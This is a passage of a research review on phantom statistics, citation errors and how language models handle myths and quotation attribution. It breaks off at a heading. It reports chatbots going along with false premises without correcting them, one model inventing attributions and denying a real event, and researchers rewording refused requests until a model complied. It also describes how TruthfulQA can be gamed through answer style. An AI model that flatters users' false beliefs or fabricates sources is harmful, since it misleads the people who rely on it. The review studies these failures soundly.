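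Critics replied that several people could make the same slip independently. But a typical reference has more than 50 likely misprints, and if each were equally likely, a particular one would appear about four times among 196, whereas one appeared 78 times. Some authors had also repeated their own misprints in later papers, and allowing for this raised the estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. The citation database had introduced errors too, since 16 of the 88 apparent misprints that the researchers checked were correct in the original articles.

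These problems are too small to undo the evidence of copying, but someone who copied a reference may still have read the paper and then taken its bibliographic details from another article. In *Read before you cite!*, their first account of the method, Simkin and Roychowdhury counted as a "reader" anyone who had consulted the original or another trusted source for those details. They later acknowledged that they could not rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper.

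The estimates also come from very famous papers, which scientists are especially likely to find in other people's reference lists. Under the same model, about four in ten scientists who cite a paper with only ten citations have consulted it. Misprints have probably become a less useful clue since 2002 because reference software fills in the details automatically.

Copied distortions are better evidence that scholars repeat claims without checking them. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage from a book by Ortega. Cole and Cole had quoted the passage with three distortions. Of the seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions. The sample is tiny, but six papers are unlikely to contain the same three changes by accident.

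Copying was less common in another case. Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article that the book had cited with the wrong title. Of these, 34 (23%) repeated the book's error. This figure may understate copying, because some authors could have copied both references from a third source that had the title right.

Scholars copy from one another, so errors in different papers are not independent. Dozens of scholars can repeat one colleague's misreading, as happened when writers took the claim of an eight-second attention span from Time and credited it to Microsoft.

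### Selective citation

A claim can also gain unjustified support when scholars cite the evidence for it and ignore the evidence against it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscle.

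Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for every English-language paper published up to October 2007 that discussed the claim. He recorded what each paper stated and which papers it cited in support. The resulting network contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

Ten of the papers reported experimental data on the claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected muscle fibres. Two others came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so other researchers apparently neglected the critical papers because of their results rather than who produced them.

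Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of references that link one paper to another, and found that 63% of them ran through a single review with no experimental data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths increased 777-fold to 220,553. Greenberg, who was studying human authors rather than language models, called this growth through papers without data "amplification".

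Some authors also changed what their sources had reported. One experiment found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years these citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Some early papers had only suggested that β amyloid might accumulate before other changes in the muscle, but later papers cited them as having shown this. Nine of the 37 citations for this part of the claim led to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

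An audit of individual quotations would catch these distortions but miss the selective citation, because a sentence that accurately reports one of the four supportive papers counts as correct even if its author ignored six papers that contradict the claim.

Greenberg's study covers only one claim and does not establish whether it is true. Greenberg works on the disease and classified the statements himself, though a colleague checked 17% of them. Citations can also concentrate on one laboratory for innocent reasons. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found that five of the six most cited researchers on chlorinated pools and childhood asthma worked in the same group, but one of them had written the study generally seen as starting this line of research.

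A similar method can identify phantom statistics. In November 2025, *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two claims about irrigation, one about food and one about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. The researchers followed the citations to the documents where they ended and checked whether those documents contained the claim and gave a source for it. Documents had cited one another for these statistics for decades, but the researchers concluded that the statistics lack empirical support.

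### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In January 1980, the New England Journal of Medicine published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids. They reported that addiction was rare among the patients who received opioids and had no history of addiction.

Leung and colleagues (2017) collected all 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017 and classified how each one presented it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid painkiller OxyContin came on the market.

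The letter did report that addiction was rare, so the 72% is not a rate of quotation errors. The main distortion was leaving out the hospital setting, because short hospital stays provide little evidence about people who take opioids at home for months for back pain or arthritis. Some authors went much further, including one quoted by CBS News who wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

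The evidence was weak even for hospital patients. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further cases, including some that doctors discovered only after patients went home. Becker also called the letter flawed in a BMJ editorial.

Juurlink and his colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. This is plausible, but counting citations can't separate their effect from that of marketing. The manufacturer of OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and others about the risk of addiction.

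### Gaps in the evidence

All these error rates rely on human judgement. In the seven audits that reported how well their judges agreed, the average kappa was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Jergas and Baethge found only one audit that reported agreement on minor errors separately, and its kappa for those errors was 0.26. The rate of major errors is therefore probably more reliable than the total.

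The error rate an audit finds also depends on which journals it covers. Mogull compared two audits of orthopaedic journals from about the same period, which found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. The rates were much closer for the two journals that both audits covered (22.8% and 20.0% for one, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other), so the overall difference may have come largely from the other journals in each sample.

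Most of the audits covered original research articles in medicine. Fewer have checked quotations in fields such as history, education and ecology. Baethge and Jergas excluded audits of websites and advertisements, and found little on review articles or editorials. The evidence covers almost none of the journalism, business writing and web pages in which many phantom statistics circulate. Error rates there could well be higher, since these texts don't usually go through peer review, but the medical audits can't establish by how much.

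Audits check the references a text cites, so they miss the many phantom statistics that are stated without one. None of the 46 medical audits counted claims that needed a source but did not give one. A slide that says people have an eight-second attention span, with no source, would not count toward any of these error rates.

An audit may count a phantom statistic as correct because the cited source contains it. If a law review article cites Microsoft Canada's report for the eight-second figure, an auditor would find the number there and accept the quotation or, at most, record it as a secondary one. The estimate of one in six therefore measures how often scholars misreport their sources, not how often they repeat numbers that have no research behind them.

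## Whether models accept common false claims more often than people do

Surveys can measure how many people believe a false claim, which audits of citations cannot, and researchers have put many of the same survey statements to language models. Models have usually done better than people when asked directly whether a famous myth is true. They have done much worse when a user assumes the myth is true and asks for help with something else. Most of this evidence concerns well-known myths, so it is only indirect evidence about phantom statistics.

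### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans created *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to measure how often models repeat falsehoods learned from human writing. It has 817 questions, including 100 on common misconceptions, and the researchers expected some people to answer each question wrong. On questions that ask for a number, GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, said a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, and GPT-J, a smaller public model, said people use about 20% of their brains, a variant of the 10% myth.

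The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a single person. But the person answered only 250 of the questions and had web access and about two minutes for each, while the models answered without web access. The choice of questions also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because for just over half of the set, the researchers tested questions on GPT-3 and discarded any that it consistently answered correctly.

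The scoring complicates the comparison further, because "I have no comment" counted as a true answer. With its usual instructions, GPT-3 gave true answers to 20% of the questions. It reached 58% when instructed to beware of common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless the answer was completely certain. The share of answers that were both true and informative barely changed, from 18% to 21%, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer. The human participant scored 87% on this stricter measure.

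Larger models gave fewer true answers. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered 37% of the questions truthfully, and the largest answered 20%. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of the decline therefore came from small models giving true but uninformative answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14% to 18%. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give an uninformative answer. They did better than smaller models on control questions, in which the researchers had changed a few words to remove the myth, such as replacing fortune cookies with chocolate chip cookies in a question about their origin. This supports the view that the larger models had learned the myths more thoroughly.

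That pattern has since disappeared. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. Post-training seems to explain much of the change, since models that have had it score well above equally capable models that have not. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance, although the creators had no human score for the new format.

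A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model avoids common falsehoods. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) concluded that the questions had entered models' training data and that some of the official answers were wrong. The style of the answers can also reveal which ones are correct. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

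The creators' new version offers one true and one false answer to each question, but it has a similar weakness. According to *Judging by the cover*, an audit from September 2026, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used six features of style, without access to the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cutting the 790 pairs of answers to 476 removed nearly all of this advantage.

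Newer tests of hallucination do not necessarily measure how often models accept common false claims. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text supplied alongside the question, so their definition excludes errors that the model repeats from its training data.

### Psychology myths

Four language models accepted fewer common psychology myths than people did in surveys. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked the models whether each of 50 statements was true or false. All 50 were myths that Lilienfeld and colleagues had debunked in a 2009 book. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The paper compared the models with two groups of psychology students, whom Meinz and colleagues had surveyed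 for a 2024 paper. One group accepted 63% of the myths and the other 51%. In an earlier survey of 829 people, the figure was 43%.

Every statement on the test counts as false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. Some of the supposed myths are also debatable, such as the statements that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups, so it may be reasonable for a model or a student to accept them.

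The models' answers depended on how the user presented the claim. The models generally accepted more of the myths when Koopman and Zuccon put "I truly believe" before each statement, and fewer when they put "I'm very sceptical of". These phrases had less effect when the researchers also gave the models a passage retrieved from a collection of web pages. The models also generally accepted fewer myths with retrieval. Llama 4's acceptance rate fell from 8% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%, or one extra myth out of 50.

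Koopman and Zuccon then replaced the retrieved passages with text that a model had written in support of each myth. They asked the model for a short passage explaining why the statement was true, with no mention of reasons to doubt it. The model refused for eight of the 50 myths, so they reworded those requests until it complied. With these passages, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but was only 4% for Llama 4. With passages that explained why each statement was a myth, acceptance fell to 8% for GPT-4o and zero for the other three.

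Given a one-sided passage, three of the four models therefore accepted false claims about as often as the students did. A similar passage on a web page could presumably have the same effect if a model retrieved it. The experiment also shows how a model can help spread a claim that it would reject if asked. Someone who wants an article supporting a myth can usually get a model to write one, and the article may then circulate without the original request.

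Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had earlier run an informal test with 48 of the same myths. In *Who believes more myths about humans*, he reports that ChatGPT got 85% right, compared with 41% for introductory psychology students and 50% for final-year students. Most of the final-year students also made each of its seven mistakes. One was accepting the claim that students learn best when teaching matches their "learning style", which 95% of those students believed. Mollick thought some of its other wrong answers were defensible. But ChatGPT also rejected myths that most students believed, including the claim that subliminal messages sell products, which 83% of the final-year students accepted. We would expect these results if a model learned both people's mistakes and the corrections to them.

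### Myths that a question takes for granted

A teacher who believes in learning styles is more likely to ask a chatbot for materials for "visual learners", a request that assumes the myth is true, than to ask whether learning styles exist. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested both kinds of question in 2025, using 20 myths about the brain and learning. They put each question 14 times to the free versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini.

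For the direct version, the researchers gave the chatbot a statement from earlier surveys of teachers and asked whether it was correct. For the embedded version, they worked with teachers to write requests that assumed the myth was true. One request was for brain-training exercises that could unlock the other 90% of students' brains, "since students only use 10%". The researchers counted an answer as an error if it gave no hint that the assumption was wrong. They then repeated the embedded requests, also asking the chatbot either to provide scientific evidence or to correct unsupported assumptions. The chatbots' error rates were as follows.

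| Chatbot | Direct question | Embedded premise | Embedded premise, with request for evidence | Embedded premise, with request for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27.1% | 65.0% | 55.7% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 66.4% | 64.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 26.4% | 51.1% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

Surveys of teachers have mostly found error rates of 40% to 60% on such statements, so all three chatbots did better than teachers when asked directly. The test also included 16 true statements about the brain, and the chatbots got only 6% to 17% of those wrong, so they were not simply answering "incorrect" to everything. This makes it less likely that a habit of answering "false" explains the low rates that Koopman and Zuccon found.

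The chatbots may have seen the published survey statements in training, along with the correct answers. The embedded questions used different wording, which alone could have caused some of the extra errors. But adding the request for correction, with the rest of the question unchanged, lowered the error rates to between 14% and 24%. The chatbots evidently could recognise most of these myths in the new wording, but usually did not point them out unless the user asked.

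Richter and colleagues attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what the user believes. A simpler explanation, at least for some questions, may be that the model can answer without addressing the false claim. For example, if a teacher asks how to stop students falling asleep and mentions in passing that the brain shuts down during sleep, a chatbot can give useful advice without discussing what the brain does at night. The researchers counted such an answer as an error, although it need not repeat the myth. An answer that recommends diagrams for visual learners does more to pass on the myth behind it, because the advice makes sense only if the myth is true.

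Asking for scientific evidence helped much less than asking for correction, lowering DeepSeek's error rate by only about two percentage points. This may be because a chatbot can look for evidence about how to carry out the user's plan without questioning the belief behind it. Users who believe a myth are unlikely to ask for correction, since they have no reason to. Moeller and Spitzer (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, recommend that teachers routinely ask for it.

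Nobody gave the embedded questions to teachers, so the study cannot show whether the chatbots did worse than people would have, and they may well not have. In an earlier survey by Dekker and colleagues, 93% of British and 96% of Dutch teachers endorsed learning styles, and a teacher who believes in them will not correct a colleague who asks about visual learners. If 40% to 60% of teachers believe the average myth, those teachers would probably leave it uncorrected, and so would others who know better but answer only the question. The chatbots' rates of 51% to 66% are similar.

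The results are also less precise than the number of answers suggests. Asking the same question 14 times measures how consistently a chatbot answers it, but adds no new myths. If a chatbot always got some myths wrong and always got the others right, an error rate of 26% on 20 myths would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points as an estimate for similar myths. There is stronger evidence for the increase in errors from direct to embedded questions, because both types of question cover the same 20 myths and all three chatbots show the increase.

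### Medical terms that do not exist

Chatbots also accept premises that nothing in their training text supports. For a study published in August 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 300 medical queries that each contained one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors nearly in half, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

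These errors were invented, since the researchers had just made up the test and no earlier text could have described it. The result suggests that a model can accept a false premise embedded in a prompt even when it has never learned the false claim. A chatbot could also accept an obscure phantom statistic because the user stated it, whether or not the number appeared in its training text. It might then add an explanation, giving the number a supporting story.

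The study did not measure how doctors would respond to the same queries. A doctor might notice that "serum neurostatin" was unfamiliar and look it up, or assume it was a new test. The scenarios also differ from ordinary questions, where most unfamiliar terms are real and a chatbot that challenged them all would be of little use. A full test would include rare but genuine terms to measure how often the caution led chatbots to reject those too.

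The same team later tested nine models with more than a million prompts, including health myths from Reddit and hospital notes with one false recommendation added. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models accepted. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded that whether the models accept a claim depends more on how it is written than on whether it is correct. This resembles the effect of the one-sided passages about psychology myths, though hospital notes have more authority and trusting them is usually reasonable.

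### Claims from retracted papers

Retracted papers provide a test that is closer to phantom statistics, because after a journal withdraws a paper, its claims remain in many news stories and other papers that never mention the retraction. For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) selected 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Most had a retraction notice, and the rest had other problems, such as a correction or a published expression of concern.

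The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small version of the model behind ChatGPT, the title and abstract of each paper and asked it 30 times to assess the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores. The model mostly criticised the 27 lowest-scoring papers as weak. In five cases it described the topic as controversial, for example the use of hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19, but not the paper itself.

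This part of the study was a demanding test because the model had to recall a retraction unprompted while following detailed instructions for scoring research. Thelwall and colleagues therefore also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers, such as that green coffee extract reduces obesity, and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model answered yes or gave another positive response about two-thirds of the time. It accepted at least one claim that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

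Two-thirds is far more than the 8% to 27% for famous myths, but the two figures measure different things. A retracted paper's claim can still be true, and other studies may support it. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, but they did not establish that the remaining claims were all false. GPT-4o mini's training text ended in October 2023, so it could not have included later retractions, and the model is less capable than most of those in the myth studies.

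Scholars also overlook retractions. Thelwall and colleagues cite research showing that articles receive fewer new citations after they are retracted, but still receive some, and that most of these later citations are positive. But no group of people answered the same 61 questions, so the study does not show whether the model accepted more of the claims than a reader with similar access to the literature would have.

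### From famous myths to phantom statistics

These results fit the prediction that models will correct a widely debunked claim when asked about it directly and will fail more often when the question assumes it is true. They do not show that models also repeat phantom statistics less often than people do. Statements appear on lists of myths because experts have noticed and refuted them, often in a popular book, whereas many phantom statistics have no published refutation.

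Questions about phantom statistics are also harder to answer with "true" or "false". The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false. But if a user asks whether 70% of organisational change programmes fail, the accurate answer is that the figure has no sound source, and the real rate might be higher or lower. A true-or-false test would not reveal much about what a model knows of the number's origin, because the model could reject the number for a bad reason or accept it because it seems plausible.

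Brief searches in late 2026 found no published test of how models handle the 70% figure or the percentages in the "learning pyramid", a diagram in which people are said to remember 10% of what they read and much more of what they do. Such a test may still exist, as may tests of other untraceable numbers. The psychology, brain and retraction studies all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better on the studies' lists, if only because the lists and their answers are now more widely available.

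Some evidence suggests that models have trouble with numbers that few people have debunked. GPT-4o mini accepted most of the retracted claims, and chatbots elaborated on medical terms that no text had described. But neither study compared models with people, who would probably do badly on obscure phantom statistics too. A manager who has heard the 70% figure at three conferences has no obvious reason to doubt it. Models could do worse on obscure statistics than on famous myths and still do no worse than the people who would otherwise write the same text.

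### A matched test on phantom statistics

A study could settle much of this by giving people and models the same tasks with the same numbers. It would need phantom statistics that have been widely debunked, such as the eight-second attention span, and others that only specialists have identified as unsourced. The claim that Indigenous lands hold 80% of the world's biodiversity might belong in either group, depending on how often corrections appear in the training text. The study would also need sound statistics from the same fields, similar in form and about as common online, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by doubting every number.

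Each number would appear in four tasks. Respondents would judge whether the claim is well supported and identify the study it came from. They would also answer a question that assumes the number is true, such as how a company can avoid being among the 70% whose change programmes fail. Finally, they would write a short piece, such as the opening of a presentation on change management, from a prompt that doesn't mention the number. This writing task matters most for amplification because it measures whether respondents introduce the statistic unprompted.

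The human participants should be people who normally write such texts, including consultants, teachers and journalists. Those working from memory should be compared with models without retrieval, and those with web access should be compared with models that use retrieval. *TruthfulQA* mixed these conditions by comparing a person who could search the web with models that could not. Graders should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. They should record separately whether the answer presents the number as fact, expresses doubt about it, names a source that does not support it, or leaves it out.

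The sound statistics would help interpret the results of the writing task. Suppose models include the phantom number in 30% of their texts and people in 20%, but models also include the matching sound number in 40% and people in 30%. Models would then spread more phantom statistics per text, but only because they use more numbers in general. If models and people used the sound numbers equally often, the ten-point difference in phantom numbers would suggest that models are worse at telling phantom statistics from sound ones.

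A study could also test whether models accept a false statistic less often after a correction is published. In November 2025, for instance, researchers reported that two widely cited irrigation statistics had no empirical support. The test could compare models whose training text ends before that date with later versions from the same developers. Later models may be more careful in general, so the test would also need to include phantom statistics that nobody corrected during the same period. A larger improvement on the irrigation statistics would be evidence that a published correction can reach models through their training text.

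The main practical difficulty would be finding enough phantom statistics. If a model either always or never repeated a given statistic, a repetition rate of 30% measured on 50 of them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 200, the margin would be about six points. Asking each question more times would not reduce this margin, and someone would have to trace each additional statistic's citations back to the documents where they end.

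## Whether models name the right author or paper

Without a search tool, language models usually name the wrong author for an obscure quotation or a little-cited paper, but they do much better with famous ones. With search, one system has come close to matching people at finding the paper behind a scientific claim. Hardly any studies directly compare models with people on quotations, which people have long credited to the wrong person.

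### How quotations drift towards famous names

Nigel Rees, an editor of quotation books, coined the term *Churchillian drift* for the way grand or belligerent sayings end up credited to Winston Churchill. Fred Shapiro, in *You can quote them*, calls people like Churchill "quotation magnets". One of his examples is the joke about a pedant's complaint, "up with which I will not put". In 1942 a magazine told the joke about an unnamed government official, and by 1948 a book on plain English had credited the line to Churchill. Richard Langworth, who has edited four books of authentic Churchill quotations, estimates in Smithsonian's *The Illustrious History of Misquoting Winston Churchill* that at least 80 famous sayings credited to Churchill may not be his.

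People came to attribute the saying "lies, damned lies, and statistics" to the former prime minister Benjamin Disraeli. Mark Twain did so in 1906, but the earliest known versions that mention statistics date from 1891, ten years after Disraeli's death. Two of them name a different politician, Charles Dilke.

Quote Investigator (2017), a website that traces sayings, has investigated the origin of the definition of insanity as "doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results". The earliest close match is in a Tennessee newspaper from October 1981, where the speaker was an unnamed woman at a meeting of Al-Anon, a support group for the families of alcoholics. A Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet printed a similar sentence the next month. In 1983 the novelist Rita Mae Brown gave the line to a character in *Sudden Death*. For several years afterward, people repeated it without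 naming anyone or said only that they had heard it somewhere.

By November 1990, a Texas district attorney had told a newspaper that Einstein said the line. Einstein had died 35 years earlier, and nobody has found the line in anything he wrote or said. The misattribution has since appeared in publications that might have checked it, including a blog post on Scientific American's *Taking Einstein's Advice* that opens with it.

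The saying was probably easy to misattribute to Einstein because it came from groups whose members stay anonymous, so there was no real author's name to credit instead. A language model could also name Einstein, either because most pages that quote the saying credit him or because the model learned no author for it and produced a name that often appears beside quotations.

### Asking models who said it

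The largest recent test is AttriBench, which Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) built from a collection of 500,000 quotations and describe in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They kept quotations of 5 to 30 words and took no more than ten from any author. They measured each author's fame by the number of Google results for the author's name.

In the original collection, 82% of the authors were White and 64% were men, and White men had the most search results. A simple comparison between groups would therefore have mixed up the effects of race, gender and fame. The researchers instead matched authors in sets of four, one from each group, with similar fame and the same number of quotations. This produced two datasets, one with 7,964 quotations from Black and White men and women, and another with 7,656 from Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. The average author in both had roughly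 100,000 search results.

Berman and colleagues then asked 11 models to identify the author of each quotation without searching. On the first dataset, GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. Kimi-K2.5 scored 22.5%. At least six of the others scored below 10%, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.7%. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame in all the models, and the link was strongest in the most accurate models.

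The models rarely declined to answer. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the quotations and the wrong name for about 60%. This error rate matters more than accuracy for the spread of misattributions, because an answer of "I don't know" doesn't misattribute anything.

The researchers turned off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, in every model that allowed it, and set it to the lowest level in GPT-OSS-120B, which didn't. Reasoning might raise these scores by helping a model reject a tempting name, although it can't supply an author the model never learned. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

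Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a human score. Few people could name the author of a random line by a moderately well-known public figure, so 27% may well be better than most people would score from memory. But people would probably leave more answers blank, and someone who needed a quotation for a speech would look up who said it.

The answer key could also contain misattributions, since it came from an existing collection. Berman and colleagues checked 200 of the attributions by hand and found two wrong, which suggests an error rate below about 4%, far too low to explain the models' scores. But they had also excluded any quotation that the collection listed under more than one author. This made the key more reliable but removed many of the disputed sayings most relevant here. For instance, they would have excluded the insanity line if the collection listed it under both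 Einstein and Rita Mae Brown. AttriBench therefore tests whether models can recall the usual attribution, and is only weak evidence of how often they repeat a popular false one.

### Differences by race and gender

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified White men about ten percentage points more often than any other group in the first dataset. Accuracy was lowest for Black women. In the second dataset, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino ones.

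Matching by search results can go wrong because a little-known author may share a name with someone famous. To check this, Berman and colleagues counted the authors' names in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The two measures agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.85 in one dataset and 0.77 in the other.

They also considered the simplest explanation, that White men's quotations appear more often alongside their authors' names. They searched for the exact words of 3,188 quotations together with each author's name. Black women's quotations had slightly more results on average than White men's, yet the models identified Black women least often. This is good evidence against that explanation, at least for the first dataset. However, the matching did not account for occupation or period, and a novelist's style may be easier to recognise than an athlete's interview remark.

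### Leaving the author out

A model can also fail to credit an author by naming no one, which Berman and colleagues call *suppression*. To measure it, they gave the models a quotation and asked for a brief summary of the context it was written in. GPT-5.1 named no one for 47% of quotations from White men and 64% of those from Black women.

Some of these failures occur because the model cannot identify the author. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second version in which they supplied five quotations with their authors, including the one in question. A model that still did not name the right person had omitted or misstated a name it had been given. On a sample of 1,200 quotations from the first dataset, this happened in about 4% of GPT-5.1's answers and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With Llama 4 Maverick, the rate ranged from 15% for White men to 26% for Black women.

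The gap between groups had disappeared for Claude in that sample, but another strong model, GPT-5.1, showed one in the second dataset, where it failed to name 12% of Asian authors and 4% of White ones.

The instructions limited answers to one sentence, which encouraged omissions. When the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant", all the models named the supplied author almost every time. Users can therefore prevent suppression easily, but only if they think to ask for the author. Suppression may also contribute to drift, because a saying that circulates without its author's name can be credited to someone more famous, as the insanity line was in the 1980s.

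### Whether wrong answers favour famous names

Berman and colleagues did not analyse which wrong names the models gave. No published study seems to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on a list of known apocryphal quotations either, so the evidence on drift is older or indirect.

*TruthfulQA*, a 2021 test of common falsehoods, has 16 questions about misquotations. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) quotes some of a model's answers to them. The model attributed "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato, though the philosopher George Santayana wrote it, and "I cannot tell a lie" to George Washington, though the line comes from Mason Locke Weems. In *Truth Forest* (2023), Meta's LLaMA 2-Chat attributed "Let them eat cake" to Marie Antoinette. People make all three mistakes, so the models probably learned them from human writing.

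Both of these papers tried to make models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity as they generated text. This removed some misattributions but also led the models to deny things that were true. *Truth Forest* lists among its corrected answers a statement that Neil Armstrong said no specific words on the moon. Similarly, in the GDELT Project's informal *ChatGPT Experiments*, ChatGPT correctly confirmed short, famous quotations but suggested that longer, obscure, genuine ones were misattributed. A test of apocryphal quotations would therefore need to include genuine ones. ChatGPT did correct a quotation falsely attributed to Lincoln when PolitiFact tried it in 2023, as we would expect for a misattribution with published corrections.

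When a model guesses, the amount of text by or about each candidate seems to matter. *T5 meets Tybalt* (2023) trained a small model to identify who wrote passages from English Renaissance plays. The model wrongly attributed more passages to dramatists who had more plays in the dataset, with a correlation of 0.86. But its two most frequent wrong answers were Thomas Heywood and James Shirley, not Shakespeare. Heywood's style was among the least distinctive in the collection, which probably made him a plausible guess for almost any passage. This resembles Churchillian drift, except that the misattributions went to a writer with plenty of ordinary text rather than to the most famous one.

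*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) suggests how common names may displace rarer ones. The researchers asked Olmo-7B, a model with public training text, for famous people who met two conditions, such as a race and an occupation. When people of another race dominated the training text for that occupation, the model tended to match the occupation and ignore the race. A model could similarly credit an obscure author's quotation to a famous person known for the same subject, though the experiment did not use quotations.

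A case from 2026 shows that current products still credit the wrong people. Wiener (2026), in *Adventures With AI*, describes asking Google's Gemini who said a line about protests in Minnesota that he had saved without its source. Gemini named Bruce Springsteen. As Wiener rejected each answer, it offered Senator Bernie Sanders, the writer Naomi Klein and the organiser Ezra Levin, and eventually denied that a rally attended by 200,000 people had taken place. The free versions of Copilot and Claude named nobody. Gemini's first guesses were famous people, but this was one conversation and Wiener never found the real author.

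Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of chatbots' answers about the news, describes the other case. Claude credited two quotations to the congressman Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, but the broadcaster NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. His name had presumably appeared in far more text than hers. About 30% of the 12,542 answers in the audit contained a factual error, but the published summary does not separate wrong attributions from wrong dates and numbers.

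### Naming a paper's authors

The effect of fame is clearer for academic papers, because citation counts give a rough measure of how often each paper appears in training text. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked for the authors. Their error rate compares the two lists of names:

error rate = (false names + missing names) / (correct names + false names + missing names)

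If a model names two of a paper's three authors and adds one false name, the error rate is 50%, because one of the four names is false and one is missing. For papers with no more than two citations, the error rate was above 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rarely cited papers made up 37% of the 1.9 million from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample.

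The models had no search tool and no option to answer "I don't know", so a user of a current chatbot would see different error rates. The results still support the prediction that invented details are more common where training text is scarce. For papers with a single author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong.

GPT-4o did far better when it could choose the right team of authors from four options. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after a correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model mostly has the information but fails to retrieve it. However, these papers' titles hardly appeared in the two public training collections they searched, so the model may instead have matched the topic to researchers who usually work on it. Consistent with this, its accuracy fell when the wrong options included a real collaborator of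 the first author, though it stayed well above chance.

The false names were not heavily skewed towards one ethnic group. Chinese names, for example, made up 17.3% of the false names and 16.2% of the names in the dataset. References that models fabricate outright may be less balanced, since *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that these references credit male-named authors somewhat too often.

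### Finding the paper behind a claim

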